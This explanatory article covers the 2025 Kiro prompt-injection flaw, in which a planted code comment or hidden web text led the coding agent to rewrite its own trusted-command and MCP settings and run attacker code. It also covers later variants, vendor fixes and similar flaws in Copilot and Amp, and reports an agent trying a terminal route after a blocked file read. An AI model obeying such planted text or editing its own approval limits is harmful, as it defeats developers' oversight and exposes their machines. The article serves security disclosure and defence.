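# The 2025 Kiro vulnerability: how planted text could make Amazon's AI coding tool run an attacker's code

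## What Kiro is and why text can steer an AI coding agent

Kiro is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that reads a software project's files, changes them, and runs commands on the developer's computer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, released a preview on 14 July 2025 and calls the product an agentic IDE (integrated development environment). By 15 July, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had told AWS that text planted in a source file could make the agent change its own settings and run an attacker's commands, according to *AWS Kiro*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The weakness came partly from how language models process text and partly from AWS's choices about which of the agent's actions needed a person's consent.

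### The product at launch

Kiro's preview launched with almost no AWS branding, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro coding agents highlight spec-driven development*, and its website credited it to a "small, opinionated team within AWS". Deepak Singh, a vice president, and Nikhil Swaminathan, a product manager, led the project. AWS already sold a coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Company sources in VentureBeat's *Amazon launches Kiro, its own Claude-powered challenger to Windsurf and Codex* described Kiro as the general-purpose tool, for developers on any platform. Developers could use it without an AWS account.

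In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh presented Kiro as a remedy for a weakness of "vibe coding", the practice of prompting an AI repeatedly until an application works. The application may run, they argued, but nobody has written down what the model assumed. Kiro therefore turns a request into a requirements document, a design document and a list of tasks before it writes the code. The reviewer in DevClass' *Hands on with Kiro, the AWS preview of an agentic AI IDE* tried this with an application to manage a rota of volunteers at game sessions. Kiro drew up 20 tasks, finished the first, and struggled with the second, where it had to connect to a database and hit an error starting a development server. An agent that sets up projects has to do things like connect to databases and start servers, so AWS gave it a terminal as well as a text editor. Kiro also had hooks, which start the agent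 in the background when the developer saves, creates or deletes a file, without anyone typing a request.

AWS built Kiro on Code OSS, the open-source core of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), so that developers could keep their VS Code settings and many of their extensions. Kiro inherited VS Code's storage conventions, including keeping project-specific settings in a folder named `.vscode` inside the project.

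The AI also came from outside Amazon. The preview ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.0, two models made by Anthropic, and DevClass found that 4.0 was the default. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. Kiro's non-AI software does that, acting on the model's output.

### One request, step by step

A developer might download a stranger's project, open it in Kiro and ask in the chat panel what one of its files does.

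Kiro starts by gathering material to send along with the developer's question. According to AI Coding Tools' *Kiro Chat Complete Documentation*, an undated third-party copy of what look like Kiro's early help pages, Kiro automatically analyses the files open in the editor. The developer can add more by typing # and the name of a source, such as a folder, the whole codebase, recent terminal output or a web page. In *Kiro* (2025), the launch-day discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Nathan Peck of AWS argued that an agent inside an editor can do more than one on the command line because it has more context, such as the open files and the editor's list of problems. That is probably true, but it also means that text written by other people can reach the agent in more ways.

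The software then sends all of this to the model. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes one such request, captured from Copilot Chat, the equivalent agent in VS Code. It contained the vendor's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the developer's question, material from the open project, and definitions of the tools the model could use, such as those for reading and editing files.

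The model returns either an answer for the developer or a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer. For the question about the file, the model might call the file-reading tool, find a reference to a second file in the contents, and read that file too before writing its explanation.

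Kiro seems to have worked the same way. CypherpunkSamurai's *Kiro AI System Prompt* contains what appears to be Kiro's system prompt, which lists the current date as 15 July 2025. A notice to the model near the top says that an autonomous process "takes your output, performs the actions you requested", under a human user's supervision. The post is pseudonymous and unofficial, though the location it gives for one of Kiro's settings files matches the one Rehberger found.

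### Why the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading

In the request that GitHub's researcher captured, each part was labeled as coming from the system, the user, or a tool. GitHub explains that the server then combines all the messages into a single text prompt, from which the model generates its reply. Markers still show where the user's turn and a tool's output start, but they are part of the same text, and only training makes the model likely to treat the parts differently. No separate mechanism stops the model from acting on a sentence in the wrong place, such as an instruction in a tool's output.

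Databases once had a similar problem, which was properly fixed by letting programmers write a query with a blank in it and supply the contents separately. The database never runs those contents as a command. Prompts have no equivalent way to separate commands from supplied text.

A coding agent has a further difficulty because some of the text in a project should direct it. Kiro has "steering" files, plain text files in the project that set out things like naming conventions and preferred technologies, and by default it includes them with the developer's requests. The task list in a specification and a typical README are also full of instructions. A blanket rule that file contents never count as instructions would break features that AWS advertised, so the model has to judge whether the developer would want it to follow each passage, and an attacker can write a passage to influence that judgement.

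An attack called indirect prompt injection exploits this. The attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a source file or a web page, so that the system follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker only needs access to something the agent will read, not to the developer's computer or account. Kai Greshake and colleagues gave an early description of the attack in 2023.

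Planted text does not steer a model every time. GitHub's researcher tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that tool output could mislead all of them into doing something quite different from what the user had asked. The models often did not follow the planted instructions right away, and the researcher had to word them carefully to get a result. Sonnet 4 seemed the most thoroughly trained to resist, but the researcher could still trick it reliably. The post gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how much better Sonnet 4 did. These are all mid-2025 models, but Sonnet 4 was Kiro's default model at launch. Copilot Chat also ran its models at the setting that makes replies to the same prompt most consistent, which helps with coding but also makes an attack that has worked once more likely to work again.

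The system prompt that CypherpunkSamurai posted contains safety rules, including one to decline any request for malicious code, but these rules are part of the same stream of text as everything else the model reads.

### Which actions needed approval

Because nobody could rely on the model, the protection had to come at the next step, where the software either runs a tool call or waits for a person to approve it. GitHub describes this kind of confirmation as VS Code's primary defence against prompt injection. It also acknowledges that confirming every action would be tedious, so VS Code runs some tools, such as the one for reading files, without asking.

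AWS set different approval rules for file changes and terminal commands in Kiro. The default mode, Autopilot, let the agent change files in the open project without prior approval, though the developer could review or revert the changes afterwards, or interrupt the agent midway. Even in Autopilot, DevClass met approval prompts before Kiro installed packages or ran commands with npx, a tool that runs JavaScript packages. The early help pages are inconsistent about commands. The copy at AI Coding Tools lists running commands among the things Autopilot does without asking at each step, but further down it describes Kiro as asking for approval before running any command. DevClass's hands-on test supports the second description, at least for commands the developer had not approved in advance.

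The alternative was Supervised mode, in which the developer reviewed the agent's file changes. Accounts differ on when the review happened. DevClass described prompts for approval before any change, and the release notes for version 0.1, in AWS's *Preview release* (2026), mention an option to "approve each change manually". According to the system prompt that CypherpunkSamurai posted, users could revert changes after Kiro had applied them.

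The order matters because any program that watches the file can act on an edit that reaches the disk before the developer sees it, and reverting the edit does not undo what the program did. In VS Code, GitHub's researcher found that the edit was already on disk by the time the "keep" button appeared, and the button did nothing. For Kiro, the May 2026 text of AWS's *Privacy and security* says the agent writes to disk in both modes and warns that Supervised mode is "not a security control". That text describes a later version, but it fits the posted system prompt better than it fits DevClass's description, so it is more likely that the preview also wrote edits to disk before asking the developer about them.

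Kiro let developers keep a list of trusted commands, which the agent could run in the terminal without asking, so that they didn't have to keep approving the same harmless commands. When the agent did ask, developers could modify the command, reject it, run it once, or run it and trust similar commands from then on. They could also edit the list by hand, using an asterisk to mean "anything". For example, the pattern `npm *` covers all the commands of npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript.

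According to the December 2025 version of AWS's *Terminal integration*, Kiro compares only the beginning of a command with the trusted pattern. A developer who trusts every command that starts with `npm` therefore also trusts anything someone else chains onto the end of one, and an asterisk by itself matches every command. The early help pages use the same kind of wildcard, so the preview probably matched commands similarly. By December, Kiro also had a denylist of strings that trigger an approval prompt even for a trusted command. The early pages don't mention anything like it, so AWS may have added it after the launch.

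### Settings files that act as permissions or programs

Separating file changes from commands only works if changing a file cannot cause a command to run. In Kiro's preview, it could, because of where Kiro stored two parts of its configuration.

One was the list of trusted commands. Developers could set it for all their projects or for a single workspace, meaning the project folder open in the editor. Embrace The Red reported that the preview stored the list in the workspace, in the file `.vscode/settings.json`. This is an ordinary text file that can also hold settings such as the editor's colour theme. But anyone who could edit it could decide which commands ran without the developer's consent, and under Autopilot the agent could edit it freely.

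The other was the list of MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source method for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that supplies such tools, such as one for searching AWS's documentation. In the preview, these servers were local programs; a later release added support for servers elsewhere on the internet. Kiro read the list from a file named `mcp.json`. Each entry gives a command and its arguments, which Kiro runs on the developer's computer to start the server. The command is supposed to start an MCP server, but it can be any command, as GitHub's researcher showed with the equivalent entry in VS Code. An entry can also name tools that the agent may use without approval.

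According to the system prompt that CypherpunkSamurai posted, Kiro's MCP servers reconnect automatically when the configuration changes, so a saved change took effect without a restart. The prompt describes two copies of `mcp.json`. One was in the developer's home folder, outside the workspace, and the agent could reach it only through shell commands, which normally required the developer's approval. The other was in the workspace, under `.kiro/settings`, where the agent could create or modify it with its ordinary file tools. If both copies defined a server with the same name, the workspace copy took precedence. AWS had a sensible reason for giving the agent this access, since a developer may well ask Kiro to set up an MCP server.

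VS Code's Workspace Trust feature lets a developer open an unfamiliar project folder in a restricted mode that stops tasks from running automatically, limits certain settings and switches off Copilot Chat. This works well when the folder already contains dangerous settings. It helps much less when the developer inspects the folder, sees only harmless-looking settings and decides to trust it, but a source file inside contains instructions for the agent to write the dangerous settings itself.

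## How Kiro could be made to change its own settings and run commands

Johann Rehberger's attack on Kiro fitted this last case, because the project's settings were harmless until the agent read a source file and changed them. Rehberger has worked in security testing for more than twenty years, according to his *Speaker Profile* on the conference site of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. He built teams at Microsoft and Uber that attacked the companies' own systems to find weaknesses, and later directed a similar team at the games company Electronic Arts. He writes the blog Embrace The Red.

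### The Month of AI Bugs

The Kiro post was part of The Month of AI Bugs, a series that ran through August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, with Kiro at number 26. Other posts covered products including ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the series aimed to raise awareness of security flaws in AI agents, especially coding agents, and to draw attention to vendors who had not responded to reports.

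The programmer Simon Willison summarised the first fifteen posts halfway through the month in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). Every attack began with an AI system reading untrusted content, and in what he called "an alarming number of cases" the vendor had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days. AWS, however, had fixed the flaws Rehberger found in Kiro by the time he published his post.

Rehberger tested Kiro on 15 July, which he gives as its release day, though the preview had come out the day before. He used tests he had already developed for coding agents in general. His slides for a talk that December, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), list questions to ask about an agent's tools, including which could do the most harm and whether the agent needs the developer's consent to use them. Kiro could use its file-editing tool without consent.

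### Instructions in a comment

For the demonstration, Rehberger wrote a short C program that asks for the user's name and prints a greeting. At the top he put a comment, a note for human readers that the compiler skips. It opened with what looked like an ordinary description of the program, followed by instructions for Kiro. If anyone asked it to explain, describe or read the file, Kiro was to print a greeting from Rehberger, edit a settings file, open the Mac's calculator, print a closing message and stop.

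The comment was in plain English, and a developer who read the file would have noticed it. But people often ask an agent to explain a file because they haven't read it.

The developer didn't have to compile or run the program, which as published has one closing brace too many and wouldn't compile anyway. Asking Kiro what the code did was enough to set off the attack, so the usual advice not to run a stranger's code until you know what it does wouldn't have prevented it.

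Rehberger's comment gave the model detailed instructions, naming the editing tool, the settings file and the entries to add. It also covered the possibility that the file or its folder did not exist yet.

### Trusting every command

When the developer asked about the program, the comment reached the model along with the code. The model called the editing tool to change `.vscode/settings.json`, the workspace file that held the list of trusted commands, and Kiro saved the edit without asking for approval. The list now contained a lone asterisk, which matches every command. The model then called the terminal tool to open the calculator, and Kiro ran the command because it matched the list.

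The two steps had to come in that order, because if the model had tried to open the calculator first, Kiro would have shown the developer the command and waited for approval. The approval check for terminal commands never malfunctioned, but the attacker's text had already determined what was on the list that the check used. Kiro must also have started using the new list immediately, since the whole attack took a single prompt from the developer.

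The same edit turned the editor's colour theme red, which was partly a joke but also showed that the agent had changed the settings.

In its help page on the terminal, as updated in June 2026, AWS calls a lone asterisk "over-permissive" and advises developers to use wildcards only if they completely trust the environment. This is good advice for developers who edit the list by hand, but it doesn't help if the agent has added the asterisk.

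### Adding an MCP server

For the other route, Rehberger planted instructions telling the agent to add a server to `.kiro/settings/mcp.json`, the workspace's list of MCP servers. The "server" was Python code that opened the calculator, and Embrace The Red reported that the code ran as soon as Kiro saved the file.

Kiro itself runs the command that starts a new server, so this time the model didn't need to call the terminal tool. The list of trusted commands didn't apply, so a developer who had trusted none would have been just as exposed. Requiring approval for each of the new server's tools wouldn't have helped either, because the command has already run by the time the agent can use them.

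| | Trusting every command | Adding an MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| File changed | `.vscode/settings.json` | `.kiro/settings/mcp.json` |
| What triggers execution | The agent runs a terminal command after changing the list | Kiro saves the file and starts the new server |
| Safeguard that fails | Approval for terminal commands, because the list now covers all of them | Approval for terminal commands, because Kiro starts servers without going through it |

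The MCP route requires the model to make only one harmful tool call instead of two, so it may have been more reliable. Rehberger didn't compare the two routes.

### An agent that can edit its own limits

Both routes worked because the agent could edit the settings files that limited it. Rehberger suggested that AWS make the agent ask the developer before writing any file, and that AWS move sensitive settings, such as the trusted commands, out of the workspace.

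Rehberger calls the wider pattern the "AI Kill Chain". It starts with a prompt injection, which produces a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. It ends with automatic tool invocation, in which the program's actions take effect with no human check. Willison stresses this last step because many vendors rely on asking a person to confirm each action, and an agent that can rewrite its configuration can turn those confirmations off. He classes this as privilege escalation, in which the agent uses its permission to edit files to get a permission it lacks.

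*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies an older principle to a nearly identical flaw in Amp, another coding agent. The principle is that nothing should be able to tamper with a system's "trusted computing base", the parts its security depends on. Those parts include a settings file that determines which commands need approval. The paper recommends that agents should be unable to change such files, and that any change should need human approval.

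Supervised mode would not have stopped either attack. AWS's October security bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), confirms that in either mode, planted instructions could make Kiro run arbitrary code without human approval, through the editor's settings or the MCP settings. Rehberger's post doesn't discuss the modes.

### How far the evidence goes

Security researchers often demonstrate an attack by opening the calculator because it is harmless and easy to notice. Opening it in Kiro is good evidence that an attacker could have run almost anything the developer could, since neither route limited the choice of command. *AgentHopper*, the last post in Embrace The Red's series, describes a self-spreading program that Rehberger built as an experiment, with a safety switch that required his approval before the program acted on each code repository. Its instructions for Kiro reused the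 trusted-commands route to download and run the program.

Rehberger showed only one way of getting the instructions to Kiro, the comment in the source file. He argued that they could also arrive in an uploaded image or the result of a tool call, but he reported no test of either on Kiro. A different team later confirmed part of this by hiding instructions in a web page that Kiro fetched. Those instructions led newer versions of Kiro to run the team's code within one or two attempts (Fishbein, 2026, *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*).

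AWS and Rehberger disagree about what an attacker needs. AWS says in its bulletin that the Kiro issue "requires local system access to inject instructions", whereas Rehberger describes a remote attacker who controls data that Kiro processes. AWS may have meant that the planted text has to be on the developer's computer, as it was in the demonstration. Rehberger's description is better, because developers often download other people's projects, and an attacker can plant text in one without having access to the developer's computer.

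Rehberger published no success rate, so how often the attack worked is unknown. Tests on other tools suggest the rate could have been high. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) measured 314 attacks on Cursor, another AI code editor, and found success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% across five development scenarios. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a later article on the same testing framework, gives a wider range of 41% to 84%. But these tests put the instructions in files of coding rules, which, like Kiro's steering files, an assistant is meant to obey. The Kiro attack used a comment in a C program, which a model has much less reason to obey, so its success rate may well have been lower. Even a low rate would be a problem, because an attacker can plant the same comment in many projects and, as Fishbein points out, one success is enough.

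Rehberger's tests also covered a very early preview, and the details of both routes come from him alone. In its bulletin, AWS also thanks the security company HiddenLayer and a researcher with the handle MaccariTA for reporting problems, but the bulletin covers Amazon Q Developer as well as Kiro, and AWS doesn't specify who found what. MaccariTA is Ari Marzouk, who found over 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions, including Kiro, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site unrelated to the forum Hacker News.

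### Severity

Rehberger argued that vulnerabilities like this should rate at least "high" (7.0 to 8.9) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10. He thought there was also an argument for "critical" (9.0 or above), especially because developers run agents on their main work computers. He didn't calculate a score, and AWS didn't issue a CVE, a public catalogue entry that usually includes a severity score.

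The "high" rating is easy to defend. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that gives an attacker full control, and requires no account but some action by the victim, scores 8.8 if the attack comes over a network and 7.8 if it counts as local. Both scores are high, so the disagreement over "local system access" doesn't change the category. A sceptic might also rate the attack as difficult, because the model may not follow the planted instructions. That would lower the local score to 7.0, which is still high.

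A "critical" rating is harder to justify. The same flaw scores 9.6 only if the attack comes over a network and also crosses from the vulnerable program into something under separate security control. The agent got around a set of approval prompts, but Kiro was already running on the developer's computer, and the commands it ran with approval ran there too. Rehberger nonetheless compares the attack to an escape from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running risky software.

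### Agents that do this unprompted

Rehberger is also "pretty convinced" that agents will in future exploit flaws like this without an attacker, because they can read their own documentation, find the setting that allows more commands, and change it to get a task done. His demonstration doesn't test this, since the comment specified exactly what the model should change.

The first half of the prediction, that an agent could find the setting, seems safe because AWS's public help page names the setting and explains what an asterisk does. Whether an agent would change it without being told to is harder to judge, and the evidence is indirect. Willison's *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”* discusses an attack on Google's Antigravity editor in which planted text told the agent to collect credentials. The editor blocked its file-reading tools from opening the file that held them, so the model tried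 a terminal command instead, without being told to.

Ordinary users have also complained about tools ignoring their instructions, allowlists or approval settings. Such complaints make up 16.5% of the cases in *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), a study of security and privacy problems in AI code editors. In one case, a user reported that Cursor had made a git commit, which records changes to a project's code, although the command wasn't on the allowlist. Some of these cases may be due to bugs in the approval software rather than the model's behavior, and none of the examples involves an agent rewriting its own permissions.

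Rehberger warned at the December talk that "the model is not a trustworthy actor in your threat model", according to heise online's *39C3*. For Kiro, this means the protection can't depend on the reason the agent attempts to edit a settings file. Blocking the edit works equally well whether the attempt results from planted text or from the model's work on a legitimate task.

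## Amazon's fix and the related flaws found in 2026

AWS released a fix 17 days after Rehberger reported the attack. AWS said the fix added an approval step in only one of Kiro's two modes, and not the default one. About six months later, two other teams found that planted text could still make Kiro write files that ran an attacker's commands.

### The fix of August 2025

Rehberger reported the flaws to AWS on 15 July 2025. AWS says it released the fix in version 0.1.42 on 1 August. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that AWS had addressed the flaws in that version by 5 August, which is consistent with AWS's date. He thanked the company for acting quickly but noted that it had no public bounty programme to pay for this kind of research.

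AWS published its account on 7 October in security bulletin AWS-2025-019, more than a month after Rehberger's post. Most of the bulletin concerns Amazon Q Developer, and only two sentences explain the Kiro flaw and its fix. AWS acknowledges that the attack worked in both Autopilot and Supervised mode, then says that version 0.1.42 requires human approval "for these actions when configured in Supervised mode". AWS repeats the Supervised mode condition in its upgrade instructions, so the wording is probably deliberate.

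Autopilot was the default mode. If the bulletin is taken literally, a developer who installed the update and stayed in Autopilot got no new approval prompt, and AWS didn't advise anyone to switch modes. The fix may have done more than the bulletin describes. Rehberger listed the flaws as fixed, but he didn't say which mode he checked or whether he repeated the attack.

Rehberger had recommended that Kiro ask before writing any file and that AWS move sensitive settings out of the workspace into the user's profile. The bulletin describes a partial version of the first change and doesn't mention the second. AWS had a practical reason not to adopt the first in full, since an agent that asks before every write is no longer on autopilot. But AWS could have required approval for only the few files that control permissions and start programs, which would rarely have interrupted anyone.

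The bulletin also lists Kiro 0.1.42 as both the affected version and the fixed one. AWS probably left out a less-than sign by mistake, since the Amazon Q entries have one before the version number.

### A task that runs when a folder opens

On 2 February 2026, researchers at the security company Cymulate reported a way to run commands through another file in the `.vscode` folder. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) explains that Kiro inherited VS Code's tasks feature, which projects use for jobs like starting a development server. A project lists its tasks in `.vscode/tasks.json` and can set a task to run as soon as someone opens the folder.

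The researchers planted instructions in material that Kiro would read, such as a README. Kiro's file-writing tool then created a task file containing the attacker's command, without asking the developer. The command ran the next time the developer opened the project. They also found that text from a web search could trigger the same steps.

Rehberger's attack ran its command immediately. This one runs its command later, possibly days later, so it is harder for a developer to connect the command with whatever Kiro was reading when it wrote the file. The task file also works in other editors based on VS Code. If the developer shares the project with the file included, colleagues who open and trust the folder could run the command too.

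Workspace Trust offered little protection, because Kiro asked the developer to trust the folder only once and the planted text could arrive at any time afterwards. Kalendarov and colleagues point out that VS Code already stopped its agent from changing workspace settings without approval.

AWS assigned this flaw the identifier CVE-2026-10591 on 2 June 2026, after Cymulate published its research. The official record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), rates its severity 8.8 out of 10, the same score the 2025 attack would get if it counted as remote.

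By 2026, AWS had changed what it counted as a remote attack. Its 2025 bulletin referred to "local system access", which fits Rehberger's demonstration only in the sense that the planted comment was in a file already on the computer. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes the Cymulate attack to "remote unauthenticated actors". That wording also describes the 2025 attack better, because both attacks use planted text to make the agent write to a sensitive file.

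Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.11, which asks for approval before the agent changes files like the task file. Developers could easily have missed the update's importance, because Kiro's release notes, *MCP Registry Governance, Model Governance, and Document Attachments*, cover the three features in the title and don't mention a security fix.

### Hidden text in a web page

Nine days after Cymulate's report, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security reported a new version of Rehberger's MCP route. They built a web page that looked like ordinary technical documentation and hid instructions in it as white text one pixel high. A person wouldn't see the instructions, but the model received them with the rest of the page.

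In the test, the user asked Kiro to fetch the page and approved the fetch. Kiro then added an MCP server to its configuration file without asking the user to approve the change, and started the server. The "server" sent the computer's name, username and operating system type to the researchers' test program every ten seconds. According to Fishbein, Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up asking the user to approve the new configuration, but it loaded the configuration whatever the user answered.

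The researchers tested versions 0.9.2 on a Mac and 0.10.16 on Linux. The attack succeeded within one or two attempts, but this may overstate its reliability because the user's request told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions". Fishbein argues that a request to summarise a page would also be enough. This is plausible, but the post includes no separate result for such a request.

Kiro wrote to the copy of `mcp.json` in the user's home folder, whereas Rehberger's attack had used the copy in the workspace. His second recommendation, to move settings into the user's profile, stops a downloaded project from bringing its own settings, but it doesn't stop an agent that can write to the profile from changing them.

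AWS told the researchers on 3 April that the latest release contained a fix, without naming the version. The researchers confirmed that the attack no longer worked in version 0.11.130, and Fishbein published the findings on 20 July. AWS decided not to issue a CVE.

### A gap left open

The evidence suggests that AWS's 2025 fix never covered the cases used in the 2026 attacks. It is less likely that a later version of Kiro broke the fix, which programmers call a regression.

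AWS's description of the 2025 fix leaves out Autopilot, the mode Fishbein lists for at least one of the successful tests. The new attacks also wrote to different files from Rehberger's. If version 0.1.42 protected only the two files in his report, the task file and the home-folder copy of `mcp.json` would have been unprotected from the start. The CVE record for the task-file flaw covers every version before 0.11, including 0.1.42. This is some evidence that the task file was unprotected in that version, but a vendor can list all earlier versions without having tested them.

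However, according to the system prompt that CypherpunkSamurai posted in July 2025, the model could access the home-folder `mcp.json` only through shell commands. By version 0.9.2, the ordinary file-writing tool could change it. If Kiro's software enforced the earlier limit, AWS must have loosened it in between, but the limit may have been only an instruction to the model.

Testing Rehberger's original two edits in Autopilot on the versions between 0.1.42 and 0.11 would settle most of this, but neither of the 2026 reports describes such a test.

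### Other flaws, and which ones got a CVE

AWS issued CVEs for several Kiro flaws that didn't depend on the model following planted instructions. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) describes a flaw involving folder names containing commands, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes one involving the name of a colour theme. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) covers a flaw that let a malicious project run code when a developer opened it. AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) describes how Kiro on Windows ran a program planted in a project folder instead of the genuine one installed on the computer.

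The security company Mindgard reported on 11 December 2025 that a malicious project could make Kiro send sensitive local information to an attacker, and AWS fixed the flaw in January 2026 without issuing a CVE, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026).

| Made public | Flaw | Fixed in | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Embrace The Red | Planted text makes the agent trust every command or add an MCP server | 0.1.42 (1 August 2025), with approval required in Supervised mode | None |
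| 9 January 2026, AWS | Folder names contain commands | 0.6.18 | CVE-2026-0830 |
| 17 March 2026, AWS | Opening a malicious project runs code | 0.8.0 | CVE-2026-4295 |
| 2 April 2026, AWS | A colour theme's name runs code in a trusted workspace | 0.8.140 | CVE-2026-5429 |
| By 2 June 2026, AWS | Planted text makes the agent write a task file | 0.11 | CVE-2026-10591 |
| 20 July 2026, Fishbein | Hidden web text makes the agent add an MCP server | By 0.11.130 | None |
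| 4 August 2026, AWS | On Windows, Kiro runs a program planted in a project | After 1.0.212 | CVE-2026-18656 and CVE-2026-18657 |
| 27 August 2026, The Hacker News | Project contents make the agent leak data | 0.8.140 (15 January 2026) | None |

All three flaws without a CVE depended on the model obeying planted text. AWS may have been reluctant to treat prompt injection as a product vulnerability, though that makes it hard to explain why Cymulate's flaw got a CVE. AWS may have considered Fishbein's flaw part of CVE-2026-10591, which covers writes to "execution-sensitive paths" and gives the task file only as an example. The Hacker News also lists the home-folder `mcp.json` under that CVE, though the official record doesn't name it.

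These decisions matter because many companies find outdated software by checking what they have installed against the CVE catalogue. A company still running Kiro's first preview in late 2025 would have got no warning about Rehberger's attack this way. Since June 2026 it would get one, because CVE-2026-10591 applies to every version before 0.11.

### Protected paths

The approval step that AWS added in version 0.11 uses a list of protected paths, files and folders that the agent can't change without explicit approval. AWS's security page, as updated on 4 August 2026, lists eight patterns. One covers everything in a `.vscode` folder, and another covers any file named `mcp.json`. Together, these two cover the files that Rehberger, Cymulate and Fishbein's team used.

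In both Autopilot and Supervised modes, Kiro asks the developer before it writes to a protected file. Supervised mode's ordinary review happens at the end of the agent's turn, which would be too late to stop a new MCP server from starting. If the developer refuses the change, the agent skips it and continues with the rest of the task.

This is Rehberger's first recommendation, limited to the files that matter most. Any such list is weak because AWS has to anticipate every dangerous file. The August list doesn't include Kiro's hooks, which can start the agent in the background, or its steering files, where an attacker could leave instructions for later sessions. Terminal commands also have a separate approval process, so a developer who had trusted a broad range of commands might have let the agent change a protected file through the terminal.

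### The permission system of Kiro 1.0

Kiro 1.0, which was out by mid-July 2026, went further. According to Kiro's *What's new in IDE 1.0*, the agent can by default read workspace files and run read-only Git commands, but it asks before doing anything else, including writing files. Developers can save a decision so that Kiro stops asking about similar actions.

They can also still choose to let the agent edit files freely. Autopilot survives under the name "Accept file changes", and Kiro's *Permissions*, a help page updated on 18 November 2026, describes it as working the same way as before. AWS has therefore made Rehberger's first recommendation an option for ordinary files. For the files that control Kiro itself, it has built in rules that developers can't remove on their own computers:

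- Kiro refuses any attempt by the agent to write to its settings folders, both in the project and in the user's home folder. This blocks Rehberger's MCP route and Fishbein's version of it.
- Kiro always asks before the agent writes to `.vscode`, even in a workspace that the developer has trusted. This covers Cymulate's task file. It also covers hooks, which the August list of protected paths had left out.

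A refusal is the stronger protection because it works even if the developer isn't paying attention. A developer who has asked Kiro to set up a project may expect it to create a task file, and so approve the change without reading the command inside. But the refusal also means the agent can no longer set up an MCP server by editing those files, even when the developer wants it to.

Version 1.0 also implements most of Rehberger's second recommendation. Kiro keeps the developer's permission rules, including those for a single project, and the record of trusted workspaces in the home folder. The agent's file-writing tool can't change either. A downloaded project can still include its own permission rules in custom agent profiles, which are files that define specialised versions of the agent. But Kiro ignores these profiles, along with the project's MCP servers and steering files, until the developer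 trusts the project.

The new system also splits chained commands and checks each part, so an attacker can no longer run a second command by adding it to the end of a trusted one. However, terminal commands may still get around the file rules. According to the help page, those rules limit what a command can write when the developer has turned on a sandbox for commands. This suggests that without the sandbox, an approved command could still change Kiro's settings.

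A newer mode, "Approve for me", uses an AI model to check actions that no rule covers. The model approves those it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers the rest to the developer. An attacker might be able to mislead this model too. But the built-in rules for settings files take priority over it, so a mistaken approval wouldn't reopen the routes Rehberger used.

Kiro's changelog shows that AWS paused automatic updates while rolling out version 1.0 and turned them back on by 18 August, so some developers at first had to download the new version themselves. Version 1.0 also had the Windows flaw with planted programs. The permission system didn't prevent this because Kiro ran the program when the developer opened the folder, without the agent doing anything.

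### Attacks on real users

There are no public reports of anyone using these flaws against Kiro users. Rehberger and Fishbein's team ran their demonstrations on their own computers. Gridinsoft, a security company, found no reports of real attacks using the hidden web text (*AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*). For the flaw Cymulate found, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded the exploitation status as "none" on 2 June 2026.

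CISA made that entry on the day the CVE came out, so it doesn't cover later events. In late October, GCVE listed a statistical forecast of about a 0.8% chance that someone would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

The absence of reported attacks is mildly reassuring, but such attacks would be easy to miss. An attacker can plant text in a README or on a web page and change it later. Because Kiro routinely edits files, a harmful edit could look like its normal work. A developer who discovered weeks later that someone was using their stolen credentials would have little reason to suspect a page Kiro had summarised.

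## The same weakness in other coding agents

Rehberger had already seen the same flaw in other coding agents. On 29 June 2025, about two weeks before Kiro's release, he reported to Microsoft that GitHub Copilot's agent could switch off its own approval prompts. In early July he found that Amp could give itself permission to run new commands. By December, Ari Marzouk had found related flaws in every AI code editor he tested. Vendors still disagree about which of these flaws they are responsible for.

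### Copilot, Amp and Amazon Q

Copilot's agent in VS Code could create and change workspace files without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Rehberger therefore looked for workspace settings worth changing and found an experimental one that turned off every approval prompt. It worked in the ordinary version of VS Code on Windows, macOS and Linux. In his demonstration, he used a comment in a source file to instruct Copilot to turn the setting on and then open the calculator. This is almost the same as the attack on Kiro's trusted commands, except that the Copilot setting also removed approval prompts for other actions, such as browsing the web.

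Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its August 2025 security updates as CVE-2025-53773. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported the flaw, and Marzouk seems to have found it independently. If three researchers found it around the same time, attackers could probably have found it too.

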